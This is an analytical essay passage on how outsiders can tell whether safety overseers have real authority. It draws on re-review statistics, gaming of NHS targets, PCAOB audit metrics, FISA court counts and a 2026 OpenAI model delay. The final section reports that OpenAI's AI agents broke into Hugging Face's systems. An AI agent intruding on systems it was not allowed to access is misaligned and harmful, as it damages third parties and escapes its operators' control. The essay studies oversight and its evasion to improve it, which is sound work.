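The match depends on the assumptions. If the company abandoned bad proposals instead of repairing them, each overseer would still refuse 3.6 proposals but receive fewer, so the refusal rates would be about 3.8 and 5.6 percent. The strength of anticipation matters much more. The table compares the original assumption with a company that responds half as strongly, so that the bad share is 0.4(1 − 0.5*a*), and with one that does not respond at all. The last column gives false approvals (bad proposals the overseer approved) as a share of all approvals.

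| Company's response | Chance of catching a bad proposal | Bad share of submissions | Refusal rate | False approvals, as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 36% | 3.6% | 33.6% |
| Full | 90% | 4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Half | 10% | 38% | 3.8% | 35.6% |
| Half | 90% | 22% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| None | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 90% | 40% | 36.0% | 6.3% |

If proposers anticipate refusals weakly or not at all, the refusal rate is informative, because a strong overseer refuses far more than a weak one. Even if proposers make 80 percent of the full response, the strong overseer would refuse about 10 percent of submissions and the weak one under 4 percent. Anticipation can therefore explain a very low refusal rate only if proposers respond almost completely to the threat of refusal.

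They also respond to what they believe about the overseer, which may be wrong. Suppose a weak overseer, with *a* at 0.1, has the reputation of a strong one. The company submits only four bad proposals, and the overseer stops 0.4 proposals on average. This overseer has real influence, but would lose most of it if the company discovered how little it catches.

### Re-reviewing approved proposals

The most direct test, based on the last column of the table, is for someone independent to review a random sample of approved proposals again and count how many a fully informed reviewer would have stopped. Under full anticipation, each overseer approves 96.4 of its 100 submissions. The weak one's approvals include 32.4 bad proposals, or about 34 percent, and the strong one's include 0.4, or about 0.4 percent. The test also distinguishes the two at the other strengths of anticipation.

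The re-review does not need a large sample when the difference is this big. In 20 approvals by the weak overseer, a perfect re-reviewer would expect to find about seven bad ones, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 3,000. For the strong overseer, that chance is about 92 percent. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the approvals that later led to accidents would make almost any overseer look negligent. A body that decides on four launches a year would need five years to produce 20 approvals, so an auditor might as well re-review all of them.

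The second reviewer also has to be better than the first. One who caught only a tenth of the bad proposals would find problems in about 3 percent of the weak overseer's approvals and might give the overseer a good report. This could easily happen if both reviewers relied on the same summary from the company. The second reviewer therefore needs the original test data and preferably should not know what the first decided. An auditor could also test the second reviewer with planted errors.

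Competent reviewers may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. This might happen with animal experiments approved by research committees, a field where researchers have tried re-review. A disagreement about values doesn't make an approval false, so the auditor should set the standard before the sample is drawn and ask re-reviewers for their reasons.

### Drafts and withdrawals

A company that anticipates objections should also leave evidence of this before it submits a proposal. In the model, the company repairs 36 of its 40 bad proposals for the strong overseer and only four for the weak one. Someone with access to early drafts could look for abandoned plans, added safeguards and messages that mention an expected objection. The US court that authorises national security surveillance rarely refuses an application, and its defenders similarly point to applications that the government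 changes or withdraws.

US authorities also seldom block corporate mergers. According to Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, this is because the companies restructure most of the deals that the authorities challenge. Anyone counting only blocked mergers would miss those changes.

Drafts are weaker evidence than a re-review. Companies drop projects for many reasons, including cost and poor performance, and an executive can later describe a commercial decision as a concession to safety. A message that was written when the decision was made and mentions the overseer's expected objection is harder to dismiss. Outsiders rarely see such messages, and a company that chooses which ones to release will probably release flattering ones.

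An overseer may also receive few bad proposals because some have bypassed it. *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance"* (Acs and Cameron, 2013) discusses this possibility for the White House office that reviews federal agencies' draft regulations. An agency that expected trouble might understate a regulation's cost, or split the regulation into several small ones, hoping the office would ignore them. A company could similarly call a new product a minor update. The overseer would receive fewer bad proposals, as it would if the company had anticipated a refusal and dropped or fixed them, but the danger would remain.

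### Sudden changes in the overseer

If an overseer causes caution, a sudden change in its staff, powers or membership should change how people behave. Suppose the weak overseer in the model hires excellent staff and *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Until the company notices, it keeps submitting 36 bad proposals, and the overseer now stops 32.4 of them. The refusal rate rises from 3.6 to 32.4 percent, then returns to 3.6 percent as the company adapts. A burst of refusals followed by few refusals is therefore a better sign than few refusals from the beginning. The clash between Congress and the Federal Trade Commission looks like such a burst, although the new senators differed from their predecessors in what they wanted, not in how much they could detect.

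Changes in the opposite direction are informative too. US companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large enough merger. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from $10 million to $50 million in assets, as the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) describes. Smaller mergers that harmed competition remained illegal and open to challenge, but the authorities were much less likely to hear about them.

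Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers that the change exempted with larger ones that still required notice. He also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to raise antitrust concerns, with other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributed effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. Among the larger deals, mergers between competitors did not diverge from other mergers in this way, which makes a general merger boom an unlikely explanation.

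The companies also seem to have changed what they disclosed. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found that after 2001, mergers with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices. Announcing the details of an exempt deal could draw the authorities' attention to it.

This is good evidence that an overseer can prevent many proposals while formally blocking few, but weaker evidence that the lost oversight was beneficial. A rise in mergers between competitors does not show how many of them harmed customers, as the title of Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) indicates. To find that out, someone would have to examine the deals themselves, much as a re-reviewer examines approvals.

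Other overseers have had no visible effect of this kind. Acs and Cameron studied the White House office's reviews of regulations between 1995 and 2010. Under George W. Bush, the office concentrated on liberal-leaning agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. If those agencies had anticipated objections, they should have proposed fewer major regulations, those costing more than $100 million a year. Acs and Cameron found no such decline compared with the Clinton and early Obama years, and no sign that agencies were splitting regulations up.

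The study did find fewer minor regulations, but attributed the drop to the people Bush had appointed to run the agencies. To separate the effect of appointments from that of review, it used independent commissions, whose members the president appoints but whose regulations the office cannot review. The study counted regulations but did not measure how strict they were, so agencies could have written milder ones in the same numbers. Still, it found no sign that agencies issued fewer regulations in anticipation of review, even though a demanding reviewer had been targeting some of them.

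### Whether the argument can excuse any passive overseer

A committee that does nothing can claim that it seldom refuses proposals because proposers anticipate its objections. It can cite every approval as proof that proposers respect it, and claim to have deterred any number of terrible proposals that nobody made. If it later refuses something, it can cite that as proof of strength too. Because this explanation fits any record of approvals and refusals, it is not evidence that the committee has authority.

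Political scientists had a similar dispute about "nondecisions", cases in which powerful people keep an issue from ever coming up for a decision. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that the data needed to study them were difficult or impossible to obtain, and that even the available data did not support sensible conclusions. A similar problem could arise at a company whose drafts are private and whose approved proposals nobody re-examines.

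But anticipation has effects that a passive overseer could not easily imitate. Re-reviewers should find few false approvals, early drafts should contain problems that later versions fix, and people should become less careful after a visible cut in the overseer's powers. If re-reviewers found that a third of a committee's approvals were bad, its defenders could not use anticipation to explain why it refused so little, because bad proposals were reaching it and getting through. Acs and Cameron's results also show that a search for anticipation can find none.

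A new overseer does not have to refuse something early on for proposers to learn what it will reject. They can learn from warnings, or from the overseer's conduct in an earlier job. Cameron describes Nolan McCarty's finding that presidents veto less at the start of their terms. McCarty's explanation was that Congress expects a new president to want a reputation for toughness, so it avoids provoking him.

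Wolfinger's objection remains strong where outsiders can get neither drafts nor a re-review. An unbroken record of approvals could then mean that the overseer is strong, that it is weak, or that it simply agrees with the company. Claiming that the company anticipated the overseer's objections adds no evidence. The overseer and the company are usually the ones who could supply that evidence, so it is reasonable to expect it from them before crediting the overseer for proposals that never arrived.

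## Why published indicators can become part of the ceremony

If investors and governments start to trust safety committees that can show a few refusals and some recorded dissent, companies that want this trust will make sure their committees have both, even if the committees influence nothing. On this sceptical view, organisations will learn to stage any sign of authority that earns trust, so a published list of indicators mainly serves as a guide to what to stage.

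### Oversight for the sake of appearances

Research had repeatedly found that people in organisations break formal rules and leave decisions unimplemented, yet organisations kept adding offices and procedures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them to. Having the expected structures brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. In one of their examples, organisations added safety programmes and hired safety professionals as safety became a public issue with its own laws and professions.

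General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that enforced them all would get less done. But it would lose outside support if it abandoned them. Meyer and Rowan thought many organisations therefore keep the rules on paper and let staff work around them, an arrangement called decoupling. An inspector threatens this arrangement because she might publicly reveal the workarounds. Inspection also implies distrust, and these workplaces run on the assumption that everyone is competent and means well. So the organisations try to avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony.

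Outsiders often help maintain the ceremony. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value because doing so is more stable and certain than checking them. An external review can therefore be as ceremonial as an internal one.

Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. They believed that shared confidence can lead people to make things work informally, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less where customers can easily inspect the product. Safety oversight is probably closer to the schools, because it is hard to show that anyone prevented a disaster. Their paper proposes a theory and suggests ways to test it, but does not estimate how common ceremonial inspection is.

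In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself. For example, an auditor might ask whether a hospital had a procedure for reporting errors, but not whether its patients were safe. Power wrote that this kind of audit can fail by staying separate from the work and changing nothing, or by taking over the work, so that staff concentrate on whatever they can document. In the second case, a safety reviewer might spend most of the review period writing up the review.

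The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that courts can also take a structure as proof that it achieves its purpose. US civil rights law banned discrimination by employers without saying in much detail how to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four colleagues, examined a sample of federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer compliance from the existence of such structures, without examining whether the structures worked.

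Some of those judges may still have reached the right result, since the study analysed their reasoning and did not establish which employers had discriminated. Edelman had also argued in 1992 that an office created for show can acquire staff who believe in its purpose and push for it. A ceremonial safety committee might likewise become a real one if the company appointed people who took its purpose seriously.

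### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

Two laws describe what happens to a measure when people start to act on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

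Suppose that committees with real influence record more dissent than ceremonial ones. This pattern might hold as long as nobody outside the committees counts dissents. If investors begin to reward recorded dissent, ceremonial committees will record more of it, and the pattern will weaken as Goodhart described. Campbell's law also covers damage to the committee's work, which could occur here if members fill the minutes with trivial objections and stop using them for serious ones.

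People often summarise Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that version in 1997, and it makes a stronger claim than Campbell or Goodhart did. They both described tendencies, which leaves open how much reliability a particular measure loses and how quickly.

### Targets in the English health service

England's National Health Service was a large-scale test of published indicators. From 2001 the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the local bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The ratings drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets, such as waiting times, counted most. Managers of low-rated trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror"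 and compared its reported results with what auditors, inspectors and patients had found.

Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23 percent of patients in emergency departments spent more than four hours there, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target began to count heavily towards trusts' star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 percent within a year. The target was old, so the likely cause was the new penalty for missing it.

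The rest of the UK did not adopt star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

Gaming was also common. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring emergency waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Hospitals also had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

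One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was false. Much of the data came from the trusts themselves, and no one audited it systematically. When the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients can misjudge their wait, so not all of that gap is gaming. Bevan and Hood concluded that a "significant minority" of trusts had gamed the targets, from 7 to 33 percent in the studies they cited.

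Gaming on that scale probably cannot explain all of England's lead over the other three countries, although the countries may have differed in other ways too. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who later had "no doubt" that the targets had worked by making waiting times a priority.

Indicators of real authority are likely to do worse than waiting-time targets under the same pressure. Patients care about waiting times for their own sake, so a hospital that fakes half its improvement has still treated many people sooner. A refusal or a minuted objection matters only as a sign that the committee has real authority, so manufacturing refusals makes nobody safer. Even in the health service, star ratings were a poor guide to what they did not measure directly. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of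 its adult critical care.

### The US audit regulator's metrics

Company auditors are as hard to judge from outside as safety reviewers. The public sees a standard report, which looks much the same whether the audit was careful or careless. In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, look into publishing indicators of audit quality.

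The PCAOB's *Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015) asked for comments on 28 indicators, chosen from about 70. They included partners' workloads, staff turnover, the results of firms' internal quality reviews and how often clients had to correct their accounts. One selection criterion was the danger that an indicator would become a "manage to measure" benchmark, with firms managing the number instead of the audit. The board wanted people to read the indicators together, as a "balanced portfolio", and to use them mainly to think of questions for the auditor.

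Nine years later the board adopted a shorter list in the PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024). Firms that audited larger listed companies would have to report on eight areas:

- how much of the work partners and managers did themselves
- the workloads of senior staff
- training hours
- experience in auditing
- experience in the client's industry
- retention of senior staff
- how much of the work took place before the client's year-end
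- corrections to accounts that the firm had audited

The board stopped calling these metrics "indicators of audit quality". It explained that care and scepticism are among the most important parts of a good audit and that no one can measure them directly.

Supporters of the metrics argued that investors vote on the choice of auditor with almost no information about the audit. Many large firms already published some figures, but each used its own definitions and could stop whenever it liked. Critics predicted that the metrics would become a "check the box" exercise. The board replied that many of the same critics had said nobody would use its earlier disclosures, such as the names of the partners who led audits. It said people had searched the database of those names more than 333,000 times in 2023. The searches show that people were interested in the names, but not that they chose better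 auditors as a result.

The large audit firms mostly objected that the numbers would mislead. EY (2025) told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the rules, that figures about individual audits need far more context than figures about a whole firm. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, the large firms' letters were basically the same. The firms had an obvious interest in avoiding comparison, but they could still be right about context. For example, a heavy workload might mean that a team was overstretched or that the firm had put its most sought-after people on a difficult audit.

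Cost was another objection. An accountants' group surveyed the 500 largest US accounting firms, and 36 of those that replied audited public companies. 23 percent of these firms said they would definitely leave that market or strongly consider it. The board pointed out that some of the 36 did not audit companies large enough for the rules to apply.

The timing was also controversial. The board adopted the rules on 21 November 2024, after the presidential election and 226 days after proposing them. The only member to vote against them called them rushed and not ready in her *Statement on the Firm & Engagement Metrics Adopting Release* (2024). Her colleagues answered that the board had studied the idea for at least 15 years (Thomson Reuters, 2024).

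The PCAOB withdrew the rules on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had voted. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) gives no reason. *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) reports that the board said it would work towards a version that the SEC's new leadership could approve. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, complained that audit firms had beaten investors again.

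In May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The metrics have since returned as a research project. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page says its staff will ask investors and audit committees which metrics, "if any", they would find useful.

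Because the rules never took effect, nobody found out whether firms would have gamed them. But the board had already changed the list under pressure between the proposal and the final version. It dropped metrics on firms' internal monitoring, on the hours auditors spent on risky areas and on the link between quality ratings and pay. It added training hours, which a firm can raise just by scheduling more training. The board was responding to reasonable concerns that some data were hard to collect, sensitive or ambiguous. Still, the final list mostly covered who the auditors were and how long they worked, and less of what they checked.

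### What it costs to fake each indicator

Some indicators are harder to fake than others, and the ceremonial view is too pessimistic if it implies otherwise. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a deliberate signal can still be informative if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals. An outsider should therefore ask how hard it would be for a company with a powerless overseer to produce each indicator.

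| Indicator | How a company could stage it | What staging would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and changes | Managers submit a proposal they never wanted, or leave in an obvious flaw for the overseer to find. | A little staff time, but a great deal if the refused proposal has to be a major product that is ready to sell. |
| Recorded dissent | The chair asks a member to minute a mild objection that changes nothing. | Almost nothing, whereas a staged resignation costs a member her post and requires her to keep quiet about the reason. |
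| Remediation | Staff rewrite a procedure, hold a training session and close the file. | Little if outsiders count closed files, but about as much as a real repair if someone tests for the original fault. |
| Review time | The company sends the papers weeks early and nobody reads them. | Weeks of lost sales if the product was otherwise ready, and nothing if it was not. |
| Access to raw information | The company gives reviewers a selection of harmless records, or far more than they can read. | Little if the company chooses the records, but if the reviewers choose, it has to falsify records and rely on everyone involved to stay silent. |

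Some versions of each indicator are easier to stage than others, so it matters a lot which version outsiders accept. A company can easily produce counts of refusals, objections and closed files. Giving reviewers free access to records is hard to stage, because a company with something to hide risks exposure every time a reviewer opens a file. An honest company risks much less, although it also has trade secrets and private data to protect.

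Bevan and Hood give an example of a sign that an organisation can give only by acting against its own interests. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme. It then suspended the transplants itself, before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Failures of this kind would not have lowered its rating under the later star system, so it's hard to see the disclosure as an attempt to score well.

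Checking several indicators together can also make authority harder to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body with real authority shows any given sign 80 percent of the time and a ceremonial body fakes it 50 percent of the time. The real body is then only 1.6 times as likely to show that sign. If the five signs are independent, the real body shows all five 33 percent of the time and the ceremonial one 3 percent, a ratio of about ten to one. However, two-thirds of real bodies would fail a test that required all five, which is a reason to weigh the signs together instead of treating them as a checklist.

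Five signs are worth little more than one unless they come from independent sources. If they all come from one set of records that the company prepares, a company that can fake one sign can probably fake the rest. The star ratings had about 50 measures, and trusts still gamed them, partly because the trusts supplied much of the data. The discrepancies came to light when someone used another source, such as the patient survey, or looked at the detail behind a summary figure. For instance, a graph of individual ambulance response times had a suspicious spike at eight minutes.

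For the same reason, Bevan and Hood recommend independent data audits, in-person visits and some randomness in what inspectors check. They compare this to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. An outside auditor of a safety committee could likewise announce that she will re-review a few decisions each year, chosen by lottery after they are made. The company would then have to stage every decision convincingly, and at some point it would be easier to let the committee do its job.

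## How often reviews stop or change a decision

According to official reports, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises national security wiretaps and searches in the United States, approves almost every final application it receives but changes or turns down about two in five of those the government first proposes. Critics who call the court a rubber stamp usually cite the approvals, and its defenders cite the changes.

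### Two counts of the same court

Congress created the court in 1978. Its 11 members are federal district judges whom the Chief Justice appoints for up to seven years. Each week, one of them is on duty in Washington to handle most of the applications. Only government lawyers can file applications, and the people they want to watch don't know about the hearings and cannot object.

The government normally sends the court a near-final version, called a proposed application, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the review in a document enclosed with his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the proposal against the statute, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of any weaknesses. The judge then forms a preliminary view, which the staff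 pass on to the government. The government can add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes or drop the request. Unless it drops the request, it then files a final application.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. It gave outcomes for the 250 that included electronic surveillance, and the court modified eight of those. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts bases its own yearly report on proposed applications instead.

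| Outcome in 2025 | Justice Department's count | Courts' count |
|---|---|---|
| Total with a reported outcome | 250 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | 242 (97%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 8 (3%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | No separate figure | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The two counts differ slightly in scope. The Justice Department's figure of eight leaves out four applications for physical searches alone, which the courts' figures include. Even if the court had modified all four, the department's total would be 12 of 254, or less than 5 percent. The courts' office also mentions one application that the government submitted in 2024 and the court decided in 2025, a difference too small to matter.

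The two offices divide by almost the same number, 254 and 257. The courts' office counts every final application and adds the proposals that the government abandoned after learning that a judge would not grant them. There were apparently three of these in 2025, which would account for the whole difference. The choice of starting point has a much larger effect on the number of changes. If a judge objects to a proposal and the government fixes it before filing the final version, the Justice Department counts the application as approved as filed, while the courts' office counts it as modified.

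The department's own report contains an extreme example from 2025, when the government made three applications for business records. The Justice Department counted no modifications to them, while the courts' office counted three, so the modification rate was either zero or 100 percent.

The courts' count is the better measure of the court's influence on the government because it includes the stage at which most of that influence occurs, but it still misses some. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains in its report for 2024 that it counts changes to the order the government wants the judge to sign. If the judge's questions lead the government to add facts about why it suspects someone, but the order stays the same, the office doesn't count a modification.

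The office also defines a substantive change broadly, to include new reporting requirements, changes to the description of a target, shorter authorisations and changes to the rules that limit what agencies may do with information about Americans. Each counts as one modification, although a new reporting requirement may be a minor nuisance and a change to the privacy rules could affect many people. The office counts a decision to allow some targets and refuse others as a partial denial.

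The court's figures also vary from year to year. In 2024 the court decided 307 applications for surveillance or searches and modified or partly denied 79, about 26 percent. It denied none in full. In 2025 it modified or denied 100 out of 257, about 39 percent. The rise alone doesn't show whether the judges became stricter, the government's proposals got worse, or the government sought a different kind of surveillance.

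### Walton's figure for 2013

The courts' office has published these counts only since Congress required them in 2015, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* page. Before that, the public had the Justice Department's figures, from which journalists often cited an approval rate above 99 percent. The court began keeping its own figures in 2013, the year Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to it.

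Walton reported that from July to September of that year, 24.4 percent of matters "ultimately involved substantive changes" as a result of the court's questions or actions. He excluded corrections of typing errors but included changes to the information in an application, which the courts' office now leaves out. His figure is therefore not directly comparable with the later ones, and the difference between 24 percent in 2013 and 39 percent in 2025 is not evidence that the court's influence grew.

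He wrote that most of the exchanges were informal, so it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Brenner (2013) was less careful in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, writing that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications. Brenner had been senior counsel at the National Security Agency, whose surveillance the court oversees, and thought the figure confirmed what insiders had long said. But the 24.4 percent would include an application to which the government added a paragraph of evidence, and few people would say the court had bounced it.

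Even the cautious reading suggests that the court does more than sign what it gets, because judges and their staff asked questions and the government changed its applications in response. This supports the view that outsiders should judge an overseer by its conduct, provided that they can see what it does before an application is final.

This evidence only partly supports the argument that a strong overseer has little to refuse because people anticipate its objections. After decades of practice, government lawyers still had to change a large share of their proposals in 2025, which would have been unnecessary if they could predict the court perfectly. The final applications succeed mainly because the judges tell the government what is wrong with the proposals, and less because the government anticipates their objections. Agencies may also have ideas for surveillance that they never propose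 because they expect a refusal, but neither count includes those.

The changes could also overstate the court's influence. An objection to a proposed application harms the government less than the denial of a final one, so its lawyers might ask for a longer authorisation than they need and let the judge shorten it. Both sides would look good, since the government would lose nothing it wanted and the court would be credited with a modification. The published figures don't show how often this happens.

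### Ordinary wiretaps

US police and federal agents who want to tap a telephone in a criminal investigation also apply to a judge without telling the suspect. Walton noted that judges refused only five of 13,593 such applications between 2008 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.96 percent. He said this was higher than the surveillance court's rate, even on the Justice Department's figures. Brenner took this as evidence that the surveillance court is tougher than other courts and scolded journalists for ignoring it.

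Over a longer period the ranking reverses. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke counted 11 refusals in 33,900 requests to the surveillance court between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. For ordinary wiretaps, judges approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point are a poor basis for calling either group of judges tougher. Brenner also asked how many ordinary warrants judges modify before granting them. Without that number, we can't compare Walton's 24.4 percent with the rate for ordinary warrants.

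Clarke used the comparison to argue that agencies anticipate how judges will rule, and that this explains both approval rates. Parties to a lawsuit can settle out of court, but an agency that wants a warrant must either apply or do without. Applications take time, and losing embarrasses lawyers who will appear before the same judges again. The surveillance court's judges also often give their view in advance. Few losing applications should therefore reach a final ruling.

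Other one-sided proceedings fit this prediction to varying degrees. In one year, federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that delay telling the owner about the search. The US patent office granted 92 percent of requests to re-examine a patent, and Connecticut judges granted 90 percent of requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases. The two lower rates are for proceedings in which the other side can respond later and many applicants are presumably less experienced than the Justice Department.

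Clarke acknowledged that the pattern might instead mean that all these proceedings are rubber stamps. High approval rates across several proceedings do not show that any of them involves real review, but they do make it unreasonable to single out the surveillance court on the basis of its approval rate.

### Hearing only one side

Clarke thought arguments about the approval rate distract from better criticisms of the court, particularly that its opinions are secret and that it hears only from the government. A judge can ask the government for more facts, but can much less easily ask about a fact that the government has left out and no one else present knows. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judge has formal authority but relies on the government for most of the information needed for real authority.

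This problem affects how to interpret both counts. Suppose a judge shortens an authorisation because the evidence looks weak, but would have refused it if the government had not left out relevant information. The courts' office would correctly record a modification, but the court would still have approved the surveillance. A high modification rate is therefore evidence that judges are paying attention, but not that they have all the information they need.

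Prosecutors usually use recordings from an ordinary wiretap in a trial, where the defendant's lawyer can challenge how the police obtained them. Clarke pointed out that surveillance under the foreign intelligence law generally lacks this later check, so mistakes that the judge misses are less likely to be discovered.

The 2015 law that required the courts' yearly report also provides for the surveillance court to appoint an independent adviser (an amicus curiae) when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge decides that an appointment would be inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this rule, with the same exception, to the yearly approval of a large programme that collects foreigners' communications. The surveillance court and its appeal court made seven appointments in 2024, a year with more than 350 applications.

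Seven may be enough, because most applications are routine and Clarke cited a former judge who said that new legal questions rarely arise. But the advisers mostly help with the law, so in an ordinary case the judge still depends on the government for the facts. Clarke expected that reforms of this kind would hardly change the approval rate. If he was right, anyone who judged the reform by that rate would wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

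### When two committees review the same proposal

A reviewer can also change many decisions without a consistent reason. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested this in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001). US universities have committees that must approve experiments on animals before they begin. Plous and Herzog recruited 50 randomly chosen committees and collected 150 research plans that those committees had recently reviewed. A second committee from the group then reviewed each plan without knowing the first committee's decision.

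The committees reached different decisions on nearly four-fifths of the plans. Their agreement was no better than chance, even when the experiments involved pain or the death of the animals.

Some disagreements may have been mild, for example if one committee approved a plan and the other wanted a clarification first. The second committee also knew less about the researchers and their laboratory. But if the committees had shared a clear standard, they should still have agreed more often than by chance.

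The comparison with chance matters because raw agreement can be misleading in either direction. Two committees that each approved 90 percent of plans at random would both approve 81 percent and both reject 1 percent, so they would agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Likewise, if a safety board approves nearly every launch, an outside reviewer's almost constant agreement with it would mean little.

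The animal research committees may well have had a lot of real authority as defined here, since researchers have to deal with any objection they receive. The study calls into question whether the committees' objections depended on the research rather than on which committee read it. A refusal or modification rate is evidence of influence, but finding out whether that influence makes anything safer requires a separate check.

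The study also shows that a second reviewer may reject many approved proposals simply because reviewers disagree as much as the university committees did. An auditor could check for this by giving the same sample of approved proposals to two re-reviewers who work separately. If both reject mostly the same proposals, the first reviewer should be asked why it approved them.

### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

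AI companies make far fewer major decisions than a court or a university committee, so outsiders have to look at individual cases. Three became public in the second half of 2026, and the earliest concerned OpenAI's model Astra.

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold at the beginning of September.

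OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed the model's release. It later confirmed that Astra was above the "critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

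OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement. The actual delay may have been shorter or longer, since Axios reported that the timing of the release had been unclear. OpenAI had always meant to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published what the delay cost, so outsiders cannot calculate the amount, but a few weeks are probably worth a lot of money to a company competing to sell the most capable model.

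The release did change in substance. OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. It accepted that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra may already have had some of this large improvement before the delay, so measuring the delay's effect would require comparing Astra in early August with Astra in September.

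The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the delay, or the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on it. But OpenAI's statements of 1 and 3 September use "we" throughout and name neither body. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the decision publicly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, so events and test results seem to have prompted the delay. It is unknown whether a reviewer then had to overcome resistance from managers.

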